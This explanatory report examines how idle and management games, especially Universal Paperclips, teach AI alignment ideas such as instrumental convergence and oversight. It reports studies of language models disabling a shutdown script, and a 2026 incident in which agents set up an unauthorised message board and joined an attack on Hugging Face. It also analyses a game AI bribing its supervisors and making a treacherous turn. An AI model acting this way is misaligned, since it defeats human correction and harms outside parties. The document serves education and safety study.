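# Idle and management games as teaching tools for AI alignment

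## What is an idle game, and what could it teach about AI alignment?

Some designers and teachers use two kinds of video game, idle games and management games, to explain AI alignment, the problem of getting artificial intelligence to pursue what people want. In some of these games, the player acts as an AI that has to make one number as large as possible. In others, the player runs an AI laboratory and decides how much money and staff to devote to safety. The designers and teachers hope that people who have worked within such rules for an hour will understand certain arguments about AI better than people who have only read them.

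Idle games are a type of incremental game. The usual definition of incremental games comes from the game designer Alexander King, who set it out in *Numbers Getting Bigger*, a Tuts+ article series for developers. In *The Ontology of Incremental Games*, Schmalzer (2019) reports it in three parts: the game has at least one currency or number, the number rises at a set rate with little or no effort, and the player can spend it to raise that rate. The last condition distinguishes incremental games from games like pinball, where the score also rises but the player can't spend it.

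An idle game is an incremental game that keeps producing while the player does little or nothing. Alharthi, Alsaedi and colleagues examined 66 idle games in *Playing to wait* and described a minimalist form that players leave running with little interaction. King prefers to call the whole genre "incremental" because he thinks people play for the growing number and that the player's absence is secondary.

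In a management game, the player divides limited resources among the parts of an organisation or system. An early example is *Lemonade Stand* (1979), in which the player manages stock and pays for marketing to make a profit. A serious game is one made or used for a purpose beyond entertainment, which in this report is teaching. A commercial idle game therefore becomes a serious game when a teacher sets it as homework.

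### Earning, buying and starting again

*Cookie Clicker*, which the French artist Julien Thiennot released in 2013, shows the basic loop. The player clicks on a cookie and receives one cookie. The player spends cookies on cursors that click automatically, then on grandmothers who bake, then on farms and factories. Each purchase raises the number of cookies per second, which brings the next purchase closer.

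It isn't always obvious which upgrade to buy first. Suppose a player earns 10 cookies a second and has none saved. Upgrade A costs 100 cookies and adds 2 a second, so it pays back its price in 50 seconds. Upgrade B costs 300 and adds 10 a second, so it pays back in 30. B seems the better first purchase, but buying both upgrades takes 35 seconds in either order. A player who starts with A can afford it after 10 seconds, then needs 25 more, at 12 cookies a second, to afford B. A player who starts with B saves for 30 seconds, then needs 5 more, at 20 cookies a second, to afford A.

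*Cookie Clicker* (Demaine, Ito and colleagues, 2018), a mathematical analysis of the game, explains the tie by giving each item a score of *y/x + y/G*, where *y* is the item's price, *x* is the income it adds and *G* is the player's current income. The first term is the time the item takes to pay for itself, and the second is the time it takes to save up for it. A player who plans to buy two items in a row should buy the one with the lower score first. At an income of 10 a second, A scores 50 + 10 and B scores 30 + 30, so the order doesn't matter. Saving takes less time as income grows, so A is the better first purchase below 10 a second and B is better above it.

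Whether a player should buy anything depends on how many cookies they want in the end. For a target of *M* cookies, Demaine and colleagues prove that an item is worth its price only if *M/y* is at least 1 + *G/x*, which puts the threshold at 600 cookies for both A and B. Someone who wants 500 should buy nothing and wait 50 seconds. Someone who wants 6,000 would wait ten minutes without buying anything, but only five and a half if they bought B. A player with a large enough goal reaches it sooner by setting it aside for a while to build capacity. It is also best to buy immediately, because a player who can afford B but waits 10 seconds gives up 100 cookies for nothing.

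These calculations assume fixed prices, but in most incremental games each copy of an item costs more than the last. The second article in Tuts+'s *Numbers Getting Bigger* gives the common formula, in which the price is the base cost multiplied by a constant raised to the power of the number of copies the player already owns. The constant is 1.07 in *Clicker Heroes* and 1.15 in *Cookie Clicker*. If the player in the example buys only copies of B and the constant is 1.15, the waits are as follows.

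| Copy of B | Price | Income while saving | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 300 | 10 a second | 30 seconds |
| 7th | 694 | 70 a second | 10 seconds |
| 20th | 4,270 | 200 a second | 21 seconds |
| 40th | 69,900 | 400 a second | nearly 3 minutes |
| 50th | 282,700 | 500 a second | over 9 minutes |

Income rises by a fixed amount with each purchase, while the price rises by a constant ratio, so the price eventually outgrows income. The player feels progress speed up and then stall. Designers get the player moving again by offering a new and far more productive building, or by unlocking a system the player did not know existed. In *Candy Box 2*, the player uses candy to buy even the save function and the options menu, and later buys a map that opens up a country to explore.

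When new purchases no longer help much, the player can prestige, which means restarting by choice and keeping a permanent bonus. *The Math of Idle Games, Part III* (Pecorella, 2017) collects the formulas that several games use. *Cookie Clicker* takes the cube root of all the cookies a player has ever baked, in trillions, so one trillion cookies earn one unit of prestige and eight trillion earn two. *Egg, Inc.* counts only the current run, so repeating the same run earns the same bonus each time. Pecorella thinks players like restarting because the bonus gives them a sense of power. Restarts also bring the numbers back to a size the developer can manage.

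Meanwhile, the player's own labour counts for less and less. In *Cookie Clicker*, the design researcher Sebastian Deterding (2019), whose copy of the game had logged 8,432 hours, reports that his bakeries and banks out-earned his clicking by at least ten to one. He adds that his mouse finger tires within seconds, while the buildings keep earning without a break.

### A joke that found players

The genre began in 2002 with Eric Fredricksen's *Progress Quest*, a parody of online role-playing games such as *EverQuest*, in which players killed monsters to become strong enough to kill more monsters. The player creates a character, and the program then fights the battles and completes the quests without further input. Some critics were uneasy to find that they enjoyed it.

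Ian Bogost, a games critic and professor, made *Cow Clicker* (2010) as a parody of Facebook games like *FarmVille*. The player clicks on a cow, waits six hours and may then click on it again. Players can spend clicks on fancier cows, but Deterding points out that these earn no more clicks than the plain one. *Cow Clicker* therefore hardly counts as an incremental game by King's third condition, although histories of the genre usually include it. More than 50,000 people played it at its peak, to Bogost's dismay. Some knew it was a parody, and others played for the company of other players or as a kind of cheerful protest.

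*Cookie Clicker* had the same silliness but added a working economy, with real decisions about what to buy next. Players took those decisions seriously enough to reverse-engineer the formulas, write calculators and keep league tables for speed. Demaine and colleagues prove that, with many items at rising prices, finding the fastest way to reach a given income is weakly NP-hard. This means, roughly, that nobody knows a method that stays fast when the numbers get very large.

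### Persuasion through rules

The teaching use of these games rests on another of Bogost's ideas, procedural rhetoric, which is persuasion through a game's rules rather than through words or pictures. *Cookie Clicker* players who reinvest the night's cookies every morning discover, by profiting from it, that money grows faster the longer it stays invested, a principle they could otherwise read in a leaflet on compound interest. Deterding interprets the game this way, as a demonstration that returns on capital must eventually outpace returns on labour.

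A player cannot tell from the rules alone what a game is about, since the same price formula can serve for cookies, candy or computer chips. Schmalzer uses games researcher Jonas Linderoth's distinction between a game's "system", its rules and mechanics, and its "guise", the fiction laid over them. Schmalzer also cites Bogost's view that a game gives a compelling account of its subject when the fiction and the mechanics fit closely together. A game about AI could therefore fail in two ways: its players might never connect the rules with AI, or they might connect them and come to believe something false because the rules misrepresent it.

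Bogost made *Cow Clicker* to convey a clear point through the simplest possible rules, yet thousands of people kept playing without taking the point. The same could happen with a game about alignment. Its designer can decide which actions to reward, but would need evidence about players to know what they conclude from the rewards.

### The paperclip machine and the ideas around it

Many of these games draw on a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003) imagines a superintelligence, an intellect that far outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, whose sole goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Bostrom uses it to show that an artificial mind need not have human motives. Retellings about a machine that takes an order too literally can easily miss this point. The machine would resist any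 attempt to change its goal because it judges every option by its current goal, and a version of itself with a different goal would make fewer paperclips. Later in the essay, Bostrom describes how a well-meaning team of programmers might create such a machine by making a serious mistake in designing its goal. Without malice, the machine then turns first the earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories.

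Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argues that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, a claim he calls the orthogonality thesis. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, which can serve any end. Many people's first reaction is to doubt this, because they expect so clever a machine to see that paperclips are not worth making. The dispute is over whether great intelligence would bring moral insight, and whether that insight would then move the machine to act. Bostrom answers that a system could plan superbly and still lack whatever faculty moral understanding requires. He allows that a very simple system may have no room for a complicated goal, and that a possible combination may still be unlikely or hard to build. The philosopher Stuart Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends the narrower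 claim that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist. Both philosophers are arguing about which minds are possible and do not claim to have observed this in existing ones.

Three further ideas from alignment are the ones that designers most often try to build into games.

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals tend to pursue the same means, such as resources and continued operation. A machine for proving theorems and a machine for designing bridges would both do better with more computers, and neither could do anything with its power off. Bostrom also lists better technology, better reasoning and the protection of one's present goals as common means. He allows that an agent with no easy way to gather resources may not find the investment worthwhile, much like the player who needs only 500 cookies.

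A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for what people want. Reward misspecification means rewarding a system for a proxy that diverges from what its designers want. For example, a cleaning robot that earns a point for every gram of dirt it picks up could earn more points by emptying its bin onto the carpet and picking up the same dirt again.

Oversight is the ability of people to see what a system does and to correct, limit or stop it. Because oversight takes time and money, an organisation may be tempted to do without it, but it then loses the chance to catch mistakes while they are small. For example, a bank that lets a trading program run unchecked saves a minute on every trade, but no longer has a clerk who would notice the program misreading a price.

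The idle game suits designers who want to convey these ideas because its player does little except optimise, which means choosing actions to make a stated measure as large as possible. The measure is arbitrary, such as a count of cookies, and few players ask why they want to increase it. They delay pursuing the goal so that they can build capacity first, and they buy machines to take over the work until they have little to do but watch. When Frank Lantz made *Universal Paperclips* (2017), he needed to change only the fiction, casting the player as Bostrom's paperclip-making machine.

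The three ideas do not fit idle games equally well, though. The pursuit of resources is built into the price formula, and any incremental game rewards it. Misspecification requires something of value that the counter leaves out, and *Cookie Clicker* has no such thing. Oversight is even harder to fit. *Numbers Getting Bigger* (University of Utah, 2024), a notice for a lecture by King, remarks that incremental games appear to have no way to lose, and in the basic loop, delaying an intended purchase only loses income. A player who had to wait for a human check would learn that checks are a nuisance, unless the designer added rules that made haste risky. A management game has more room for such rules because its player already divides one budget among competing needs.

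## How does playing the machine teach instrumental convergence?

Frank Lantz released *Universal Paperclips* as a free browser game in October 2017, when he was director of New York University's Game Center. The player is an AI that makes paperclips, and the only goal Lantz gives the player is to raise the paperclip count at the top of the screen. The game can teach instrumental convergence because players work out for themselves why saving money, adding processors and buying out a rival company help them raise that count.

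In Y Combinator's podcast interview *Frank Lantz* (2018), Lantz recalls that he started designing a clicker game because he liked them, and only then thought of Bostrom's paperclip machine as a theme. He also wanted to learn JavaScript. Adam Rogers reported in Wired's *The Way the World Ends* (2017) that Lantz had planned to spend a weekend on the game but spent nine months. His wife Hilary Lantz, a software designer, worked out the equations for its growth, and the designer Bennett Foddy built the battles near the end.

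According to Rogers, 450,000 people played in the first 11 days, and most of them finished. The essay *2017*, a history of the game from 50 Years of Text Games, puts the total at two million.

### From one clip to the whole universe

The game begins with a button that turns one inch of wire into one clip. An early screen reproduced in the essay shows 37 clips made, 29 of them unsold, and $2.00 in the bank from eight sales at 25 cents each. The first machine, an AutoClipper, costs $5. The player can't pay for it in clips, so they have to start caring about money. Wire costs money too, so a player who ignores sales will soon be unable to make clips.

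Computing power comes next. After 2,000 clips, the player gets processors, which produce "operations" to spend on research, and memory, which normally stores 1,000 operations per unit. According to the players' wiki on Fandom, spending 750 operations makes AutoClippers work 25% faster, and spending 12,000 unlocks MegaClippers, each 500 times as powerful as a basic AutoClipper. A player with eleven units of memory can't store enough operations to unlock MegaClippers, and so comes to want a twelfth. The AI's human supervisors decide how much computing power it may have based on how much they trust it.

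Better machines soon make more clips than people will buy, which gives the player a reason to influence the buyers. A new slogan makes marketing 50% more effective, and a catchy jingle doubles its effect. "Hypno Harmonics" then uses sound frequencies to change how consumers behave. Taking over the biggest rival costs $1 million and multiplies public demand by five. A full monopoly requires another $10 million and points earned in strategy tournaments, and it multiplies demand by a further ten.

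The first stage ends when the player releases a fleet of HypnoDrones and takes control of the Earth's resources. Money, prices and public demand then stop mattering. A player may have spent hours building up a fortune, but has no reason to miss it, because it was only useful for making clips. This change shows the difference between a means and an end more clearly than any earlier purchase.

In the second stage, the player turns the Earth into clips. Harvester drones collect matter, wire drones make it into wire, and factories make the wire into clips. All of them need electricity. One screen in the essay shows 18 factories using 3,600 megawatts, 3,356 drones using 3,356 megawatts, and 179 solar farms producing 8,950. Each factory uses 200 megawatts and each solar farm supplies 50, so once the spare power runs out, the player needs four more solar farms for each new factory. The same screen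 lists 5.9 octillion grams of available matter, close to the mass of the real Earth.

When that matter runs out, the player launches probes that copy themselves, spread through space and build more drones and factories. In one screen from this third stage, 2,385 launched probes have produced 77.6 octillion descendants, yet the player has explored less than 0.01 percent of the universe. The game can end with no matter left and the counter at about 30 septendecillion, a three followed by 55 zeros.

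Having more of something doesn't always help the player, even before the end of the game. A critic for Vice points out that a player can push demand so far beyond supply that the shortages reduce income. Before leaving Earth, players can also turn most of their solar farms back into clips to help supply the 5 octillion that the launch requires. The critic links the player's habits to the "basic drives" that the computer scientist Steve Omohundro predicted for AI systems, and describes how the last scene reverses them. With no matter left, a player who wants the final few clips has to take apart the probes, the factories, the processors and lastly the memory, which were useful only for making more clips.

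### Thinking like the machine

Lantz says in GamesBeat's *This clicker game lets you take over the world with paper clips* that players learn first-hand what it is like to be "a disembodied intelligence that is ruthlessly pursuing an arbitrary goal". He told Y Combinator that players, though intelligent, become entranced by a number they have no outside reason to increase. In PCGamesInsider.biz's *Going where no clicker game has gone before*, he calls the game "playable philosophy". He planned from the start that the player would cure cancer and bring about world peace to win over the humans, then abandon them as soon as possible.

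His claim is mostly about Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, since the player is clever and the goal is arbitrary. The player's absorption is weak evidence for that thesis. People chase clips because it is fun and stop when they get hungry or bored, so the clips serve their other goals, whereas Bostrom's machine has none. The game supports instrumental convergence better, because a player has the same reasons to want money or memory as a machine whose only goal is clips.

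Lantz also wants players to step back from the game and wonder what else in their lives works like this. When the interviewer asked whether the average player takes such lessons away, he replied that he was describing what he wanted from games, and that it might not really be happening.

Schmalzer offers a theory of how the game could have this effect. Other games also make players adapt to the computer's logic, but they usually hide the computer behind a hero or a landscape. In *Universal Paperclips*, the character is also a computer, and the player and the character follow the same rule, to make clips. The screen shows only what matters for making them. For instance, when the player releases the HypnoDrones, no picture or report shows what happens to the people below.

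One reviewer easily adopted the machine's point of view. In Rock Paper Shotgun's *Paperclips is a scary clicker game about an ambitious AI*, the reviewer watches demand for clips reach 886%, can't tell what this means for the world, and explains, "I am just a computer." The reviewer in Rhizome's *Bostrom's Basilisk* instead felt, over a few hours of play, more like an amateur researcher lending a confined AI some processing power to rehearse an extinction.

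Schmalzer compares the player's state to the "machine zone", a term the anthropologist Natasha Dow Schüll took from slot-machine gamblers, who describe a trance in which their worries and even their bodies seem to fade. He qualifies his argument by noting that players reach the game through a screen, a mouse and labels written for human readers, none of which a computer needs to deal with itself. In his view, players get a sense of how the computer thinks but never experience its perspective directly.

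The comparison is also difficult because a gambler in a trance has stopped planning, whereas instrumental convergence is a claim about agents that plan. Players learn why an AI might want more memory when they work out what the memory is for. Someone who clicks each new button as it lights up may be just as absorbed without ever doing that reasoning. Schmalzer bases his account on his own reading of the game and on reviews that call it addictive, so it can't show how many players do the reasoning.

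### When is it worth building capacity?

As in *Cookie Clicker*, buying an upgrade saves time only if the player's target is large enough. Suppose a player starts with no clips, makes 1 a second, and wants to end up with a certain number in hand. An upgrade that doubles the rate costs 60 clips, so the player has to save for 60 seconds and spend everything to buy it. Buying it gets the player to the target sooner only if the target is above 120 clips.

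| Target | Without the upgrade | With the upgrade |
|---|---|---|
| 100 clips | 100 seconds | 110 seconds |
| 120 clips | 120 seconds | 120 seconds |
| 1,000 clips | 1,000 seconds | 560 seconds |
| 1,000,000 clips | 11.6 days | 5.8 days |

The threshold does not depend on the product. Every figure in the table would be the same if the player were making vaccine doses or printed poems instead of paperclips, at the same rate and price. Two agents that care about different products will both buy the upgrade if they each want 1,000 units, and neither will buy it if they each want 100.

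Now suppose the player can keep buying upgrades, and each one doubles both the production rate and the price of the next. Every upgrade then takes a minute to save for, but is worth buying only for a target twice as large as the last one required. A player who wants a million clips should buy fourteen upgrades and then stop, which gets them there in about 15 minutes instead of the 11.6 days it would take without upgrades. A player who wants as many clips as possible has a reason to keep buying capacity for as long as there is anything left to turn into clips.

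Large or open-ended goals therefore lead agents to the same means. In *Universal Paperclips*, the goal is always open-ended and the product is always clips. The scoring also favours expansion, because clips spent on machines still count towards the main total. If spent clips counted towards the target in the example, the upgrade would save time for any target above 60.

Players see only one example of instrumental convergence, which is a claim about many different goals. They could finish the game believing that the machine is dangerous because its goal is so strange, even though a machine that made medicine would benefit from the same purchases. They also never play with a goal of only 100 paperclips, for which the best plan is to skip the upgrades.

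Small targets might not be safe in practice, though. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argues that a machine told to make exactly a million clips could never be completely sure it had succeeded. Unless its goal included saving effort, it might keep building equipment to recount the clips. A player can't discover this argument from *Universal Paperclips*, because the game's counter is always right.

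### The argument in theory

Omohundro gave an early general version of the argument, without a formal proof, in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He predicted that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would try to improve themselves, protect themselves, keep their goals unchanged and acquire resources. He argued that even a robot built only to play chess would resist being switched off. He called these tendencies drives, meaning that they will be present unless designers specifically counteract them. Bostrom's 2012 version, also without a formal proof, is more careful and claims only that certain means would help with a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations.

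In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), Alexander Turner and colleagues define power as an agent's ability to achieve a range of goals, measured by how well it could do on average across many of them. For example, an agent might have to choose between two doors. The first switches it off permanently, and the second lets it go on to any one of three final situations. If the agent's goal ranks the four outcomes at random, each is equally likely to come top, so staying on is the best choice in three cases out of four. With 99 situations behind the second door, staying on is best in 99 cases out of 100.

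This argument for instrumental convergence differs from the one in the game. The 120-clip example uses one fixed, large goal. Turner and colleagues vary the goal, and the agent keeps its options open because the choice that leads to more outcomes probably leads to the one it wants. The game doesn't convey that argument, because the player only ever wants clips.

The theorem also has demanding conditions. The agent must know exactly how its world works and choose the best possible plan, and that world must have a finite number of states. For the results about final situations, the agent must also care about the distant future nearly as much as the present. The options behind one door must include a matching copy of those behind the other. "Most goals" means most ways of assigning values to outcomes, which may look nothing like the goals that companies train into AI systems. Turner and colleagues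 warn that trained systems rarely behave optimally, and that their results don't prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power.

In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow uses decision theory to test the instrumental convergence thesis. He imagines a rational agent with randomly chosen desires and asks which kinds of choice it would tend to make. He finds that it would tend towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve its current desires and give it more choices later. He finds no general tendency towards the other items on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources or improving itself. He concludes that instrumental convergence gives at best weak support to Bostrom's fear that superintelligence would lead to catastrophe.

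The disagreement depends largely on which goals one counts. An agent with random desires may care about outcomes that money or computers can't help bring about. People are more likely to give an AI goals such as running a factory or curing a disease, and resources help with most of those. Gallow's result still exposes an assumption in *Universal Paperclips*. Resources are useful for every plan in the game because Lantz wrote the rules so that wire, electricity, planets and even the AI's own memory can all become clips.

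### Do language models resist shutdown or seek resources?

No human in *Universal Paperclips* tries to switch the AI off, so players don't have to choose whether to resist shutdown, which is the choice researchers have tested most directly. Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research gave language models a series of simple maths problems to solve on a computer the models could control. Partway through, the models received a warning that asking for the next problem would run a script to shut them down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems, which it could do by rewriting or disabling the script.

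*Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025) covers thirteen models and more than 100,000 trials. Several models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes interfered with the shutdown. In the most extreme case, a model did so in 97% of trials despite instructions not to. Behavior varied greatly between models, and small changes in the wording of the instructions had a large effect.

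Even in tasks as small as these, an agent has a reason to stay on while any work is left, because it can't finish if it is switched off. As the 120-clip example shows, buying capacity helps only when the target is large enough. The test therefore bears on self-preservation as a means, and has little to do with whether models gather resources.

Researchers disagree about whether the models were trying to preserve themselves. *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), by Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, examines an earlier version of the test. The instructions were to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, but it was unclear which mattered more. When Rajamanoharan and Nanda stated that allowing the shutdown took priority, the models they tested complied, which suggests that those models had been trying to follow instructions and had misjudged which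 one came first. Schlatter and colleagues also tried clearer instructions, which reduced resistance in many cases, but some models still resisted.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) disputes the broader conclusion. It argues that, apart from those for one model, most of the results might well be evidence against widespread resistance. It also separates the claim that some current systems resist shutdown in some situations from the much stronger claim that future systems will resist when the result would be an existential catastrophe. The maths test supports only the weaker claim. The stronger one would require a reason to think that a model that skips a shutdown script to finish its problems would also resist shutdown when the stakes for people were enormous.

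An accident in July 2026 provided evidence about resource acquisition. OpenAI was testing AI agents on a cybersecurity benchmark in which some tasks mistakenly had no legitimate solution. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated and published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* in August. About 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another had set up an unauthorised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

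Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, discussed the agents' motives on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in September. The agents had worked hard to get better internet access, and their written reasoning often described this as a "generic capability that might be helpful for the collective". Cotra thought this looked more like instrumental convergence than like earlier cases of cheating, in which models had taken only the steps that a particular cheat required. A player who buys memory before knowing which project will need it reasons similarly. An impossible task may have worked like an open-ended goal, since no amount of extra capability would have finished it.

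The evidence also allows a narrower reading. METR judged that the most serious action, the attack on Hugging Face, was mainly an attempt to find out how the benchmark scored its answers, so it was tied to the task at hand. The agents may also have learned during training that better access tends to lead to higher scores, and kept seeking it out of habit without working out again why it would help. Their written reasoning can't settle this, because a model's stated reasons may not match what produced its behaviour. There was also no comparison group of agents with solvable tasks, which might have shown whether they would have stopped gathering capabilities once they had enough.

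## How does Universal Paperclips represent human oversight?

The human supervisors in *Universal Paperclips* control the AI by limiting its computing power, and they relax the limit as they come to trust it. They never threaten to switch it off. The game shows their confidence as a single number, Trust, which the player has to bring to 100 to finish the first stage. In the third stage, the player becomes the supervisor and has to decide how far to trust probes that copy themselves.

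### How the player earns Trust

Trust appears once the player has made 2,000 clips. According to the player-written Universal Paperclips Wiki, the AI starts with 2 Trust points, which already support one processor and one unit of memory. The total number of processors and memory units can't exceed the number of Trust points, so a player with 12 points could run six processors with six units of memory, or three processors with nine. With each new point, the player chooses between producing operations faster and storing more of them.

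The game's code fits this account. 50 Years of Text Games prints the function that adds a processor, and that function deducts no Trust in the first stage. Trust therefore works as a ceiling and isn't used up by building. The function checks only that Trust is above zero, so another part of the program must enforce the ceiling.

The supervisors award a point when the clip total reaches 3,000, and another at 5,000, 8,000, 13,000 and so on. The targets follow the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the two before it, so each target is about 1.6 times the last. A player starts with 2 points and has 10 at 89,000 clips, 20 at 11 million and 30 at 1.3 billion. Reaching 100 this way would take roughly 570 sextillion clips, so the player has to find other ways to please the supervisors.

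Projects can earn the player up to 66 points of trust. Six small ones on Fandom's list, including writing a limerick and learning to understand human language, earn one point each. They require "creativity", which the processors generate while the memory is full of unused operations. Taking over the biggest rival and achieving a full monopoly also earn one point each.

Trust lets the player add processors, which speed up the creativity that earns more Trust. Under the formula printed in 50 Years of Text Games, going from 10 processors to 20 generates creativity two and a half times as fast. The supervisors' limit rises partly because the AI makes good use of the power they have already allowed it.

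### Coherent Extrapolated Volition

Most of the Trust points that come from projects depend on the project Coherent Extrapolated Volition. The player spends 500 creativity, 20,000 operations and 3,000 points won in strategy tournaments to complete it, and it earns only one point of Trust itself.

The name comes from a 2004 proposal by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky about what goal people should give a superintelligent machine. People's present wishes often rest on mistakes, and they conflict with one another, so Yudkowsky suggested that the machine work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were closer to the people they wish they were. "Extrapolated" refers to this step, and "coherent" means that the machine should act where those improved wishes agree.

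In Yudkowsky's proposal, the machine would adopt the result as its own goal, but in *Universal Paperclips* the player's goal stays the same. The project instead unlocks four good works that people will be grateful for. A cure for male baldness earns 20 points, a cure for cancer 10, world peace 12 and a solution to global warming 15, for a total of 57. The AI in the game can understand what people value and still care only about clips, as Bostrom's orthogonality thesis allows. A player who has never heard of Yudkowsky's proposal is likely to miss this, because the project looks like any other button that spends resources.

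The rewards are also out of proportion. Curing baldness earns twice as much Trust as curing cancer, even though it takes 20,000 operations and cancer takes 25,000. The joke is that the supervisors reward whatever pleases them most.

### Gifts for the supervisors

The player can buy the last points. Once the player has 85 Trust and has made 101 million clips, a project called "A Token of Goodwill..." offers the supervisors $500,000 in return for one point. The next gift costs $1 million, and the price doubles each time. Nine gifts cost $255.5 million and ten cost $511.5 million. Using Fandom's figures, a player who has made 121 million clips can reach 100 like this:

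| Source | Trust |
|---|---|
| Starting allowance | 2 |
| Clip totals from 3,000 to 121 million | 23 |
| Six small creative projects | 6 |
| Coherent Extrapolated Volition | 1 |
| Baldness, cancer, world peace and global warming | 57 |
| Takeover of the rival and full monopoly | 2 |
| Hypno Harmonics, which costs a point | −1 |
| Ten gifts | 10 |
| Total | 100 |

Vice's critic describes the gifts as bribes to make the humans allow the takeover. The AI gives up very little by buying them, because money becomes useless as soon as the first stage ends. Fandom's guide advises players to spend all their money on gifts, then stop selling clips but keep making them, so that they begin the next stage with a stock. A real supervisor might question the halt in sales, but the game's rules include no such reaction.

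In *Universal Paperclips*, curing cancer and paying a bribe both add to the same trust total. *Machine Learning Simulator*, an adaptation on Hugging Face in which the player produces AI models instead of clips, works the same way. In its code, solving protein folding adds 10 to a variable named "trust", and buying a rival start-up adds 1. The program also records which projects have been completed, and this record could be used to identify the bought points. But the variable is a single total in which bought points count as much as any others.

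### Releasing the HypnoDrones

Researching the HypnoDrones takes 70,000 operations. According to Fandom, the game describes them as "autonomous aerial brand ambassadors". They do nothing until the player releases them. A player who stores all those operations needs 70 units of memory, which leaves room for 30 processors under the combined limit of 100. A lucky player can manage with 60 or 65 units by using quantum computing to generate a burst of extra operations.

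The player spends 100 Trust to release the drones. The button's text includes the phrase "a new era of trust", which also appears in the description of Coherent Extrapolated Volition. When the stage ends, any remaining Trust disappears, and the supervisors play no further part.

At the equivalent moment in *Machine Learning Simulator*, a player with 50 Trust can either open-source an artificial general intelligence or use it for profit. After either choice, the game displays the message "Was that the right decision?" Lantz, by contrast, gives the player only one way forward and moves straight on to the next set of machines. The adaptation's question is blunt, but it at least invites players to think about what they have done before they leave.

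After the release, the player's own drones provide more computing power through "swarm gifts". According to the Universal Paperclips Wiki, which cites the game's script, when all the drones are set to "think", the size of each gift is twice the base-10 logarithm of their number, so 10 drones give 2 units and a million give 12. A million drones produce a gift every 45 seconds, which adds up to more than 100 units in under seven minutes. By comparison, Fandom estimates that a relaxed player takes three to five hours to get through the first stage and its 100 points of Trust.

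Writing the opening of a limerick takes 10 creativity and earns the AI a point of Trust. Finishing it in the second stage takes a million creativity and earns no Trust, because no one is left to give it.

### What the supervisors can and can't do

The supervisors can oversee the AI only by limiting it, and they do so weakly. They grant it Trust in response to clip totals, cures and gifts. The game gives them no way to inspect the AI's plans or to refuse Trust that the player has earned.

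They can't take computing power back either. A player can spend Trust on some projects, even points that already support processors or memory. If a player with 12 Trust and 12 units of hardware spends a point on Hypno Harmonics, Trust falls to 11, but all 12 units keep running. The only penalty is that the next point of Trust replaces the lost one instead of allowing a thirteenth unit.

A player who runs out of both wire and money can "Beg for More Wire", which means admitting failure and requesting a bigger budget. This lowers Trust by one point, the same as hypnotising the public. Real overseers would want to hear about failures early, but a system that loses its overseers' trust whenever it reports a failure has a reason to hide failures. The player is never tempted to hide this one, because the game can't continue until they report it.

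The supervisors' biggest mistake is to treat good results as evidence of good intentions. Suppose they think there is a one in ten chance that the AI is only waiting for an opportunity to take over. Curing cancer shouldn't change their estimate, because a scheming AI would do it to win their confidence and an honest one would do it to help people. But a gift of $128 million should make them more suspicious. If every scheming AI would offer the money but only one in ten honest AIs would, the chance that this one is scheming rises to just over half. In the game, the gift raises Trust instead.

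In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes a "treacherous turn", in which a weak AI cooperates because cooperation gets it what it needs, then turns against people once it is strong enough that they can't stop it. The game's first stage follows this pattern closely, except that the player may never plan a betrayal. A first-time player may not know what the HypnoDrones will do. They cure cancer because the button offers 10 points, then send the gifts and release the drones for similar reasons. The result is the same as if they had schemed from the start. This suggests that overseers who found no secret plan would still have reason to worry about what an AI would do with its next increase in power.

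The problem is worse because the most dangerous decision comes last. For most of the first stage, each additional point of Trust allows the AI one more processor or unit of memory, so a mistake by the supervisors would matter little. The hundredth point gives the AI control of the Earth. The supervisors apply the same standard to this decision as to the earlier ones, and they rely on a record from when the AI could do far less harm. They cannot reverse this decision once they have made it.

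### Why oversight feels like an obstacle

Players mostly experience Trust as a reason to wait. They have the money for more machines and can see a project they want, but can't store enough operations to buy it. The Universal Paperclips Wiki notes that, late in the stage, it may be easier to make more clips or to buy Trust, depending on the state of the player's business. It treats production and bribery as two ways to gain Trust and compares them only by convenience. This shows that a player can succeed without considering the moral difference between them. It doesn't prove that the wiki's writers missed that difference, since people write guides to help others play efficiently.

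This impatience is arguably the lesson. An agent that wants as many clips as possible has a reason to remove any limit that lowers the total, whether or not it dislikes the people who set the limit. Players don't need this explained, because they have been looking for ways to raise the limit since they first reached it. They may then find it easier to believe that a machine without malice would do the same.

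The argument against using the game to teach oversight is that players see only the machine's side. The supervisors never catch an error, and their limit slows the clip count without visibly protecting anybody. A player could reasonably conclude that oversight is a formality that capable systems outgrow, which is close to the opposite of what a teacher would want. The rules don't correct that impression, because the clip total is the only score and no human check ever raises it.

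Some of the impatience may have nothing to do with oversight. Every incremental game needs something to slow the player down, and here it is Trust. If Lantz had called the number "Cooling" and let players raise it by buying fans, they would have been just as eager to increase it. The feeling teaches players about AI only if they connect it with the fiction and then ask why the supervisors set a limit. Players who do so learn something true about a maximiser's incentives, but their impatience is poor evidence about whether people should loosen its limits.

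### When the player has to trust

In the third stage, the player has a reason to care about control because the probes copy themselves without further instructions. The player uses winnings from the strategy tournaments to buy the probes points of trust, then divides the points among their abilities. These include speed, exploration, self-replication, protection from hazards, the production of drones and factories, and, later, combat.

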